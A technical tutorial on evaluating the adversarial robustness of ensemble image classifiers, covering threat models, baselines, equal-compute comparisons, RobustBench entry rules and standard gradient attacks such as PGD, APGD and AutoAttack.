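# How to evaluate the adversarial robustness of ensembles fairly

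## What a robustness figure for an ensemble measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. An ensemble is a set of models (its members) together with a rule that turns their outputs into one prediction. Researchers have proposed many ensembles as defences against such changes, usually reporting the share of test inputs that the ensemble still classified correctly under attack. How much that figure means depends heavily on how hard someone looked for failures. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, where a "small change" is easy to define numerically. It is harder to define that way in malware detection, where, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, what matters is that the altered program still does its harm.

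### A small change to an image

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed within a stated limit so that the model misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but Google's image classifier GoogLeNet now labelled it a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes.

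Random noise of the same size would usually do very little. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the *n* weights have average magnitude *m*, and the attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε*mn*. Much of this literature uses CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so *n* is 3,072, and at ε = 8/255 the sum shifts by about 96*m*. Random shifts of that size mostly cancel out, and with weights of roughly equal size they would typically move the sum by less than 2*m*. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

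The perturbation budget ε fixes how much the attacker may change. It needs a norm, that is, a way of measuring the size of a perturbation δ, and two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A robustness figure is close to meaningless without its norm and budget. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to any single value but lets the attacker change all of them by that much. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, however the attacker spreads it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that uses budgets of ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ budget is the usual one, and it allows each value to change by about 3% of its range. The two budgets allow different perturbations. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives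 an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, while the ℓ2 budget would let an attacker change a single value by half its range.

The number 8/255 is a disputed convention. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that changes this large are unrealistic, because even simple detectors pick out nearly all of the altered images. Croce and colleagues rely on thresholds from the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real attackers poorly, but defend them because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. On that view, a good result at 8/255 is necessary for robustness under realistic conditions but far from sufficient.

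### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Write *f*(*x*) for the class that a model predicts, and let the test set hold *N* inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* with correct labels *y<sub>i</sub>*. The bracket **1**[·] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

$$A_{\text{robust}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i]$$

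Clean accuracy, also called natural accuracy, is accuracy on unperturbed images. The minimum in the second line makes robust accuracy a worst-case measure, so an image counts as correct only if no permitted perturbation causes an error. Since δ = 0 is always permitted, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

For networks of useful size that minimum is out of reach. Croce and colleagues note that finding it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice means that the work explodes as the network grows. Random sampling is no substitute. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. Evaluators therefore run an attack, a search procedure that proposes a perturbation δ<sub>a</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*) within the budget for each image, and they count what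 survives:

$$A_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta_a(x_i))=y_i]\ \ \ge\ \ A_{\text{robust}}(\varepsilon)$$

Every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. When the attack produces a misclassified input, that image is not robust. When it produces none, either no such input exists or the search was too weak to find it, and the image is counted as robust in both cases.

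Suppose an ensemble classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack breaks 300 of them, leaving a robust accuracy of 60%. A second attack breaks only 250, which would give 65% on its own, but the first attack missed 100 of those. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds gives 50%. The true figure might be 50%, or it might be much lower, even 5%. Adding attacks in this way can lower the figure but never raise it, and no number of failed attacks can show that it is exact. A comparison between two defences can therefore be badly unfair even if nobody cheats, because the defence that faced the weaker attacks looks better. *Position* (2025), a critical assessment of the field, lists non-rigorous evaluation among the obstacles to progress even on small perturbations.

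*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard at ℓ∞ 8/255. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The robust figures come from AutoAttack, a widely used fixed suite of four attacks. The 75.28% figure means that AutoAttack failed on about three quarters of the test images, but it doesn't show whether another attack would succeed on them.

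Certification approaches the true value from below. A certified method proves, for a particular image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, and the share of correctly classified images with such a proof is a lower bound:

$$A_{\text{certified}} \le A_{\text{robust}} \le A_{\text{attack}}$$

Randomised smoothing, which Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) mention in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, is the best-known way to certify a lower bound on robustness. It adds Gaussian noise to the input and gives a guarantee for ℓ2 budgets. Certified lower bounds are often far below a model's true robustness, especially when its developers did not train it with certification in mind, so Croce and colleagues left them out of their benchmark.

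### How several outputs become one

An ensemble of *M* members needs a combination rule. Let *z<sub>m,c</sub>*(*x*) be the logit, or raw score, that member *m* gives to class *c*, and let *p<sub>m,c</sub>*(*x*) be the probability that the softmax function computes from those scores:

$$p_{m,c}(x)=\frac{e^{z_{m,c}(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_{m,k}(x)}}$$

The three usual rules pick the class *c* that maximises one of the following:

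$$\text{averaged logits:}\quad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_{m,c}(x)$$

$$\text{averaged probabilities:}\quad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,c}(x)$$

$$\text{majority voting:}\quad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k z_{m,k}(x)=c\big]$$

Averaging logits, averaging probabilities and majority voting can give different labels for the same image. For example, an ensemble might have three members and two classes, cat and dog. The first member's logit for cat is 8 higher than for dog, and each of the other two has a logit for dog that is 2 higher than for cat. Averaged logits give cat, because 8 − 2 − 2 is positive. After softmax, the cat probabilities are 0.9997, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.41, so averaged probabilities and the vote both give dog. If the gap for the last two members were only 0.4, their cat probabilities would rise to 0.40 and the average to 0.60, so averaged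 probabilities would switch to cat while the vote would still give dog.

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, one member that is badly wrong can outweigh two that are right, so an attacker need not fool most of the members. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) observed this in trained ensembles. Robust accuracy depends on both the members and the rule that combines them, so a figure measured under one rule does not carry over to another. According to Yu and colleagues, the developers' own figures for four well-known defences (ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS, discussed below) are all based on averaged probabilities.

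### Why people expected ensembles to resist attack

The case for ensembles grew out of a worry that keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than one might hope. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which show how to change the input to increase the model's error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or only examples made on another model, called a surrogate. Using a surrogate makes sense because adversarial examples transfer between models. *TRS* (2021) defines a transferable example as one where the surrogate and the target both classify the original input correctly and both misclassify the altered version.

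If adversarial examples transfer between models because the models share weaknesses, an ensemble whose members have different weaknesses should be hard to attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) explains this geometrically. Each member has a region of perturbations that fool it, and a perturbation that fools several members must lie where their regions overlap. The smaller the overlap, the fewer directions the attacker can use. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) still relies on this expectation when it states that an attack must deceive a majority of the members, but that claim is too strong for ensembles that average their members' outputs.

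In an early test, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. With a budget of 0.25, the ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on adversarial examples aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples aimed at a single member. Different seeds had evidently not given the networks different weaknesses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trace this to "non-robust features", patterns that help a network predict the label but mean nothing to a person and break under slight noise. Networks that learn from the same data tend to pick up the same ones. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, also warns against relying on an ensemble whose members have similar weak points in their decision boundaries.

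The overlap argument works well against a perturbation made for one member, but a white-box attacker can search for the overlap directly, even if it is small.

Designers responded by training ensembles to be diverse. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), which trains members to agree on the right class but spread their remaining probability differently over the wrong classes. A perturbation that pushes one member towards "deer" then need not push another there too. GAL (gradient alignment loss), from Kariyappa and Qureshi, penalises members during training when their loss gradients point in similar directions. DVERGE trains members on one another's vulnerabilities. For example, it alters a picture of a ship until one member's internal features match those of a horse, then teaches the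 other members to classify the altered picture as a ship. TRS encourages misaligned gradients and also smoothness, a limit on how fast each member's gradient can change, because gradients at right angles at one input could otherwise align a short distance away.

Two further families change how the members reach a decision. Error-correcting codes, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give every class a string of zeros and ones; each member learns to predict one position in the string, and the ensemble answers with the class whose string lies closest to the members' joint output. A randomised ensemble instead draws one member for each prediction, taking member *m* with probability α<sub>m</sub>, so that the attacker cannot know which one will answer. Its accuracy on a single input becomes an expected value,

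$$L(x,y)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[f_m(x)=y],$$

where *f<sub>m</sub>* is the prediction of member *m*. Random selection is also cheap, since only one member runs at a time; *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the extra computation of leading all-member ensembles at four to five times.

Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences, but the designs are still in use. *Two is Better than One* (2025), for example, builds a newer ensemble defence out of ADP, GAL and DVERGE, among others. Kariyappa and Qureshi designed GAL against black-box transfer attacks. Yang and colleagues designed DVERGE mainly for the same purpose, and suggested adding adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples made against it) for white-box robustness. A high score against transferred examples can be accurate and still be almost no evidence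 of robustness against an attacker who has the ensemble's weights.

An attack with full access to the weights can still miss adversarial examples that exist. One cause is gradient masking, a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to the attack. The resulting robustness figure is still a valid upper bound, but it is too loose to be useful, and readers cannot distinguish it from a robust model's figure by looking at the number alone. Masking is a particular concern for ensembles because GAL and TRS deliberately make their members' gradients conflict, and Yu and colleagues observe that conflicting gradients can average out to a small or inaccurate overall signal. To address masking, Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Even strong existing attacks do not qualify at their default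 settings, because their makers tuned them against older defences.

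## Setting the rules: attacker, model and comparisons

Before running an adaptive attack, an evaluator must decide what the attacker may do, exactly which model to attack, and which other models to compare it with. Vagueness about any of these usually favours the defence. Most of the rules go back to the 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following their checklist blindly because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences of the time failed at least one.

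### The attacker

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one there may be no way to disprove a robustness claim by experiment. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (8/255, rounded). An ensemble's developers must also state whether the attacker knows the combination rule and what the attacker can learn about any random draws.

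The attacker's goal is usually to cause any wrong label. Causing one particular wrong label is harder, so counting only those successes makes the ensemble look more robust. An attack can still target each wrong class in turn to search for any error, which sometimes works better than moving the input away from the correct class.

Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to keep to the norm and budget that a defence's developers state. If the developers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is worth knowing about but does not refute that claim, because the change can have an ℓ2 length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. Croce and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for using excessively large perturbations and threat models other than the ones the defences had trained for. If developers claim robustness in general, attackers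 are not limited to one norm and budget, and Carlini and colleagues would also try rotations, shifts and random noise on the model.

The guidance on attacker knowledge follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows the whole system apart from a small key. A secret is acceptable only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the model. An ensemble's combination rule meets neither condition. It is hard to replace because there are few plausible rules, and switching between them changes the ensemble's accuracy. Anyone with the members' weights can also work out the rule by computing the output under each candidate for a few images and checking which one matches the ensemble's output. Even without knowing the rule, an attacker can look for a perturbation that makes every member prefer the same wrong class,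 which defeats averaged logits, averaged probabilities and majority voting at once. If robust accuracy drops when the attacker learns the rule, the lower figure is the one to report.

The term "white-box" can describe different levels of access. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, distinguish an attacker who can obtain a model's outputs and gradients from one who also knows its architecture and weights. They built a randomised ensemble of three image classifiers, each behind a small trained filter. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% under AutoAttack, which uses outputs and gradients, but 18.2% under an attack that exploited knowledge of the design.

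A randomised ensemble may keep its random draws secret if it makes a new draw for each prediction and the attacker knows the probabilities. A random choice that the defender makes once and reuses is hard to keep secret. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a fixed random vector added to every output, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Query limits apply to black-box attacks, which can need more than 100,000 queries per image, so a low limit can make a weak model look strong. A limit is reasonable if the deployed service enforces one. The evaluator should also say whether each query returns a label, a set of probabilities or every ensemble member's output. A cap on white-box steps is much harder to justify because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

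### The model under attack

The attack should target the whole system as it will run, from the raw input to the final label, including any preprocessing and the rule for combining the networks' outputs. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) show that the combination rule alone can change measured robustness. They adversarially trained four networks together as one CIFAR-10 ensemble. With the same weights, it had 49.7% robust accuracy when averaging probabilities and 48.7% when averaging logits. Neighbouring entries near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard often differ by less than that.

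Some ensembles do not use the same members for every input. *Two is Better than One* describes an ensemble of pruned networks (networks with many weights removed) that consults its members one at a time and stops once the prediction seems settled. With half the weights removed, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.35% with early stopping and 50.76% without. The paper suggests that members conflict more in a larger group. But gradients do not pass through the hard stopping decision, so a weaker attack might explain some of the gain. Either way, evaluations need to report accuracy separately with and without early stopping.

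A more mundane mistake is to leave the network in training mode, so that dropout keeps switching off randomly chosen units. Boytsov and colleagues note that a PyTorch model in this state behaves much like a randomised ensemble, and that AutoAttack gives only an easily missed warning when it detects randomness. Batch normalisation is also a problem in training mode, because it rescales each image's activations using the other images in the batch. An evaluator can quickly catch both problems by classifying the same image twice on its own and once in a batch, and checking that the logits agree up to rounding.

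Developers can save others some of this trouble by publishing the exact weights they evaluated and a one-line script that runs the full ensemble. Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier study of defences from a 2018 conference in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

### Four baselines

A robust accuracy of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how a simpler model scores under the same attacks. An ensemble needs at least four such comparisons.

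One comparison is with the ensemble's best single member. When Grefenstette and colleagues attacked their four members separately, robust accuracy ranged from 23.7% to 43.9%, so the ensemble's 49.7% beat all of them. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found instead that, in language models that take in images through several vision encoders, the least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole system. Joint training may explain the difference, and an evaluator can only tell which pattern holds by attacking every member. The best member can also be too weak a baseline, because members trained together may depend on one another. The best of Grefenstette and colleagues' four had only 79.1% clean accuracy, against 84% for a network of the same design trained alone.

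Another comparison is the same ensemble trained without its diversity term, the part of the training objective that pushes members apart. Without this comparison, a developer can credit diversity with gains that come from averaging or from adversarial training. Ideally nothing else changes, but that is hard to achieve. *Two is Better than One* includes a similar test, in which removing the term that keeps its pruned networks compact cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.13% to 31.59%. According to the paper, the likely cause is a smaller ensemble, since fewer networks fit within the size limit without the term. The drop is therefore weak evidence of the term's direct effect.

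The third baseline is one larger model with the same total compute as the ensemble. It matters because *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that a single larger network could match ensembles' gains in accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness to shifts in the data. The paper did not study adversarial attacks, but extra compute could explain ensembles' gains there too. For example, *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020) reports that eight models trained at a budget of 0.22 matched the robust accuracy of one model trained at 0.5, with 6.4% higher clean accuracy. The ensemble's extra compute could account for that result, since it used eight networks instead of one.

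A few experiments come closer to comparing models at equal compute. The figures below are robust accuracies under ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255. Grefenstette and colleagues used 500 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image along the gradient and projects it back within the perturbation limit. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* used the ARC attack, and *Two is Better than One* used AutoAttack.

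| Source and data set | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Grefenstette and colleagues, CIFAR-10, similar parameter counts | Wider network: 47% | Two networks trained separately: 47%; trained together: 52% |
| *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles*, CIFAR-100, about 0.3 billion operations per prediction | One MobileNetV1: 23.45% | Four ResNet-20s: 21.36% |
| Same source, about 1 billion operations | One ResNet-18: 24.15% | Three MobileNetV1s: 26.63% |
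| *Two is Better than One*, CIFAR-10, 2.2 million parameters | Best pruned network: 45.36% | Several pruned networks: 48.13% |

The CIFAR-100 results are mixed. Four small ResNets did worse than one MobileNet, which also had much better clean accuracy (51.87% against 43.62%), but three MobileNets did better than one ResNet-18 while using slightly less compute. Both comparisons change the architecture as well as the number of members, so neither isolates the effect of ensembling.

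Grefenstette and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, because they widened a network of the same kind until it had about as many parameters as the pair. Two separately trained networks did no better than the wide one. Training the pair together, with attacks aimed at the whole ensemble, added five points. But *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies* (2018) found no such benefit for a pair of small ResNet-20s. Under a 20-step attack, the pair reached 47.28% when trained together and 47.86% when trained separately. Both results predate AutoAttack, and stronger attacks might change them.

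The 2025 result in the last row is more favourable to ensembles. The pruned ensemble matched the full network, which scored 48.02%, with about a fifth of the parameters. But it was selected from a pool of twelve trained pruned networks, so training compute was not equal, and the evaluation used only standard attacks. Parameter count is also a rough measure of compute, since removing 80% of the parameters made prediction only 1.86 times as fast. On this evidence, ensembling can add a few points with equal resources, but not reliably.

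The last baseline is a single adversarially trained model with the same budget and training data. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Differences in training data can easily outweigh the effect of an ensemble. In a 2021 snapshot of the RobustBench leaderboard, one method reached 66.56% robust accuracy with extra training data. A version limited to the standard training set and synthetic images reached 64.58%, even though it used a deeper network. That difference of about two points is most of the gain some ensembles show in the table above.

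Published baselines need the same care. If a defence's developers claimed 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the figure to compare against is 80%.

### Equal steps or equal compute

Suppose an evaluator compares an ensemble of five equal-sized networks with a single network of that size. Each step of a gradient attack on the ensemble needs a forward and a backward pass through all five members, so a 100-step attack takes 500 pairs of passes on the ensemble and 100 on the single network. The evaluator could give each attack 100 steps or 100 pairs of passes, but 100 pairs allow only 20 steps on the ensemble.

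That can change the result completely. Grefenstette and colleagues also attacked ordinary networks that had no adversarial training:

| PGD steps | One network | Two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 52% |
| 20 | 9% | 38% |
| 500 | 4% | 2% |

The ensemble seems to give a lot of protection after five attack steps, but it gives none after 500. If both attacks had been limited to 20 pairs of forward and backward passes, the single network would have faced 20 steps and the two-network ensemble only ten, which would have made the comparison even more misleading.

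Equal steps would not have been enough here either, as the first two rows show. It is safer to run each attack until further steps stop helping, then report the number of steps and passes. The two rules also stop conflicting when the baseline is the larger model. If one pass through the single network takes as much compute as one pass through all five members, 100 steps take the same compute on both.

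### Which models RobustBench accepts

RobustBench settles many of these questions by fixing the data sets, budgets and attack suite, and its maintainers rerun the evaluation themselves. A standard test can't measure every model reliably, so Croce and colleagues set three conditions for entry.

A model's gradients must not be zero almost everywhere, because gradient attacks would then have no direction to follow, and the alternatives are weaker or need tailoring to the defence. An ensemble that averages its members' outputs normally meets this requirement, but a bare majority vote would not, because its output stays constant until some member changes its label.

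The model must also be deterministic, which excludes randomised ensembles. Random choices make gradient estimates noisy and turn robust accuracy into an expected value. Finally, the model must not solve an optimisation problem for each input before answering, because differentiating through that process is difficult or takes a lot of computation.

Croce and colleagues accept that these conditions may bias the leaderboard, and have promised to relax them if reliable standard tests appear for the excluded models. The project's page on PyPI, the Python package index, still lists all three conditions, but exempts defences with provable guarantees. Developers must also provide a public paper and the model's weights. Entries without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

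The RobustBench leaderboard includes deterministic ensembles. MixedNUTS, which combines a ResNet-152 with a WideResNet-70-16, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A single WideResNet-70-16 has 93.25% and 70.69%, so ranking the two by robust accuracy alone would hide the ensemble's 1.94-point gain in clean accuracy. The 69.71% comes from an adaptive attack by the MixedNUTS developers, while AutoAttack gave 70.08%. RobustBench shows the lower figure whenever an outside evaluation finds lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack.

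A model can meet the conditions and still get an inaccurate score. One accepted model scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues lowered that to 7.40% just by giving one of the suite's four attacks 30 random starts instead of one.

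## Running the standard white-box attacks until they converge

Standard attacks come first because they take little effort to run and are often enough to expose a weak defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers without adjusting it to any of them. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten points. However, an ensemble is harder to connect to these tools than a single network, and default settings can end the search far too early.

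### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks on image classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack needs a loss *L*(*x*, *y*), a number that should grow as the model gets closer to misclassifying the image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log *p<sub>y</sub>*, where *p<sub>y</sub>* is the model's probability for the correct class. Starting from a random point within the budget, PGD repeats

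$$x_{i+1}=\Pi\big(x_i+\alpha\, g_i\big),\qquad g_i=\begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x_i,y) & \text{for } \ell_\infty\\[4pt] \nabla_x L(x_i,y)\,/\,\|\nabla_x L(x_i,y)\|_2 & \text{for } \ell_2\end{cases}$$

Each step runs the image forward through the model to get the loss, then backpropagates to get the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every pixel value then moves up or down by the step size α. The projection Π brings the result back within ε of the original image and keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. For example, if a pixel's original value is 0.500, ε is 8/255 (about 0.031) and α is 0.01, three upward steps from that value give 0.530. A fourth would give 0.540, which the projection cuts to 0.531.

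Foolbox, a library of attacks, uses 40 steps of ε/30 by default for ℓ∞ and 50 steps of ε/40 for ℓ2, both with a random start. The farthest an attack can travel is the number of steps times the step size, which is 1.33ε for the ℓ∞ default. But the permitted range for each pixel value is 2ε wide, so a value that starts near one end can't reach the other, even if every gradient points the right way.

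Checking the predicted label after every step and keeping the first success also helps, because an attack can reach a wrong class at step 60 and return to the correct class by step 100. An evaluator who checks only the last image will count that attack as a failure.

### Adjusting the step size automatically

Croce and Hein blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range at once, and shrinks them when progress slows. It also adds momentum by combining 75% of the new PGD step with 25% of the previous move.

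A 100-step APGD run has checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint increased the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size did not change at that checkpoint. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The evaluator chooses only the total number of steps.

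APGD is only slightly stronger than well-tuned PGD. On 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss was 54.84% under the most successful of six PGD variants and 54.00% under APGD. Changing APGD's loss lowered the average much further, to 48.53%.

### Why the loss matters so much

The gradient of cross-entropy shows what can go wrong. With logits *z* and probabilities *p*,

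$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, *p<sub>y</sub>* is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is nearly zero. Computer arithmetic can then round the gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying a model's logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its predictions. One CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested had 93.52% clean accuracy and 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy. APGD with a different loss reduced its accuracy to 0.49%, and to zero when it targeted each wrong class in turn.

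Cross-entropy can also give a higher loss to an image the model classifies correctly than to one that fools it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered versions of the same image. The first has a loss of 1.196, but the model still classifies it correctly, giving the right class a probability of 30% and the strongest wrong class 20%. The second has a lower loss, 1.057, but fools the model, which gives the right class 35% and a wrong class 57%. This can happen because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right class, while misclassification also depends on whether a wrong class has a higher probability.

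A loss based on the margin addresses this directly. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, so a negative margin means a misclassification. The Carlini-Wagner loss is simply the margin with its sign reversed:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y)=-z_y+\max_{i\neq y}z_i .$$

It still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could cause numerical trouble here too. Croce and Hein therefore divided by another difference between logits, which gives the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. If *z*<sub>(*k*)</sub> stands for the *k*-th highest logit, the untargeted version and the version for a target class *t* are

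$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},\qquad \mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})} .$$

Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes neither the untargeted nor the targeted DLR loss. The untargeted loss needs at least three classes because it uses the third-highest logit, and the targeted loss needs at least four. Neither works for a malware detector with two classes, where the plain margin loss is a reasonable substitute. In Croce and Hein's comparison of ℓ∞ models, the Carlini-Wagner loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than five points better.

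### FAB and AutoAttack's default settings

PGD looks for the highest loss inside a fixed budget. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the evaluator then checks whether it fits the budget. In its targeted form, FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class *y* and a wrong class *t* by a flat surface. It estimates the distance to that surface as

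$$d=\frac{|z_t-z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_t-\nabla_x z_y\|_q},$$

with *q* = 1 for ℓ∞ budgets and *q* = 2 for ℓ2. The attack projects both the current point and the original image onto the surface, moves to a point between the two projections, and overshoots slightly to get across the real boundary. When the label changes, FAB records the perturbation, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and starts again from there. It has no step size to tune. Rescaling the logits does not affect it either, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor.

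Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, their published code, give these settings for the gradient-based parts of the standard version, each with 100 steps:

| Attack | Runs per image | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1, no restarts | Any wrong class |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9, one per target | The nine highest-scoring wrong classes |
| FAB, targeted | 9, one per target | The nine highest-scoring wrong classes |

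The fourth part is Square, a black-box attack that uses no gradients. AutoAttack runs the attacks in order, each only on the images for which all the earlier attacks failed. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet. AutoAttack+, a version that takes more compute, adds untargeted DLR and FAB attacks and runs all its untargeted gradient attacks with five restarts.

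FAB does not always strengthen AutoAttack, but it is worth keeping for a new ensemble because nobody yet knows whether it will help. In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues tested different combinations of AutoAttack's attacks against three adversarially trained networks and a fourth with obfuscated gradients. On one of the adversarially trained networks, APGD with cross-entropy had a success rate of 28.6% under the ℓ∞ budget, and adding targeted APGD raised it to 32.2%. Adding FAB as well did not raise the success rate further, but it increased the average number of forward and backward passes per image from 1,440 to 3,290. The results for the other networks were similar. FAB did better in Croce and Hein's 2020 results, where one model had a robust accuracy of 33.61% under targeted APGD, 31.19% under FAB and 29.35% under the full suite.

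### Carlini-Wagner and Brendel-Bethge

Two further gradient attacks are common additions to AutoAttack. The Carlini-Wagner attacks come from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which used them to defeat an early defence called defensive distillation. They have no fixed budget. As Tramèr and colleagues summarise them, they maximise

$$L(x',y)-\lambda\,\|x'-x\|_p$$

and search over λ for the smallest perturbation that still works. A large λ keeps the perturbation small but may prevent success, and a small λ does the opposite. Each value of λ needs its own optimisation, so a Carlini-Wagner attack with 1,000 iterations is less thorough than it sounds. Now that APGD can use a margin-based loss, the main thing the full attack adds is a different way of searching.

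The Brendel-Bethge attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), differs much more from PGD. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, which may look nothing like the original. A binary search between the two images finds a point on the decision boundary, and the attack then follows the boundary towards the original image. At each step it estimates the boundary's direction from the gradient of the margin, then finds the move that brings it closest to the original without leaving the boundary, exceeding a maximum step length or producing invalid pixel values. Staying near the boundary is useful because gradients are most likely to be informative there. A very confident model may have almost no gradient around the original image, where PGD starts.

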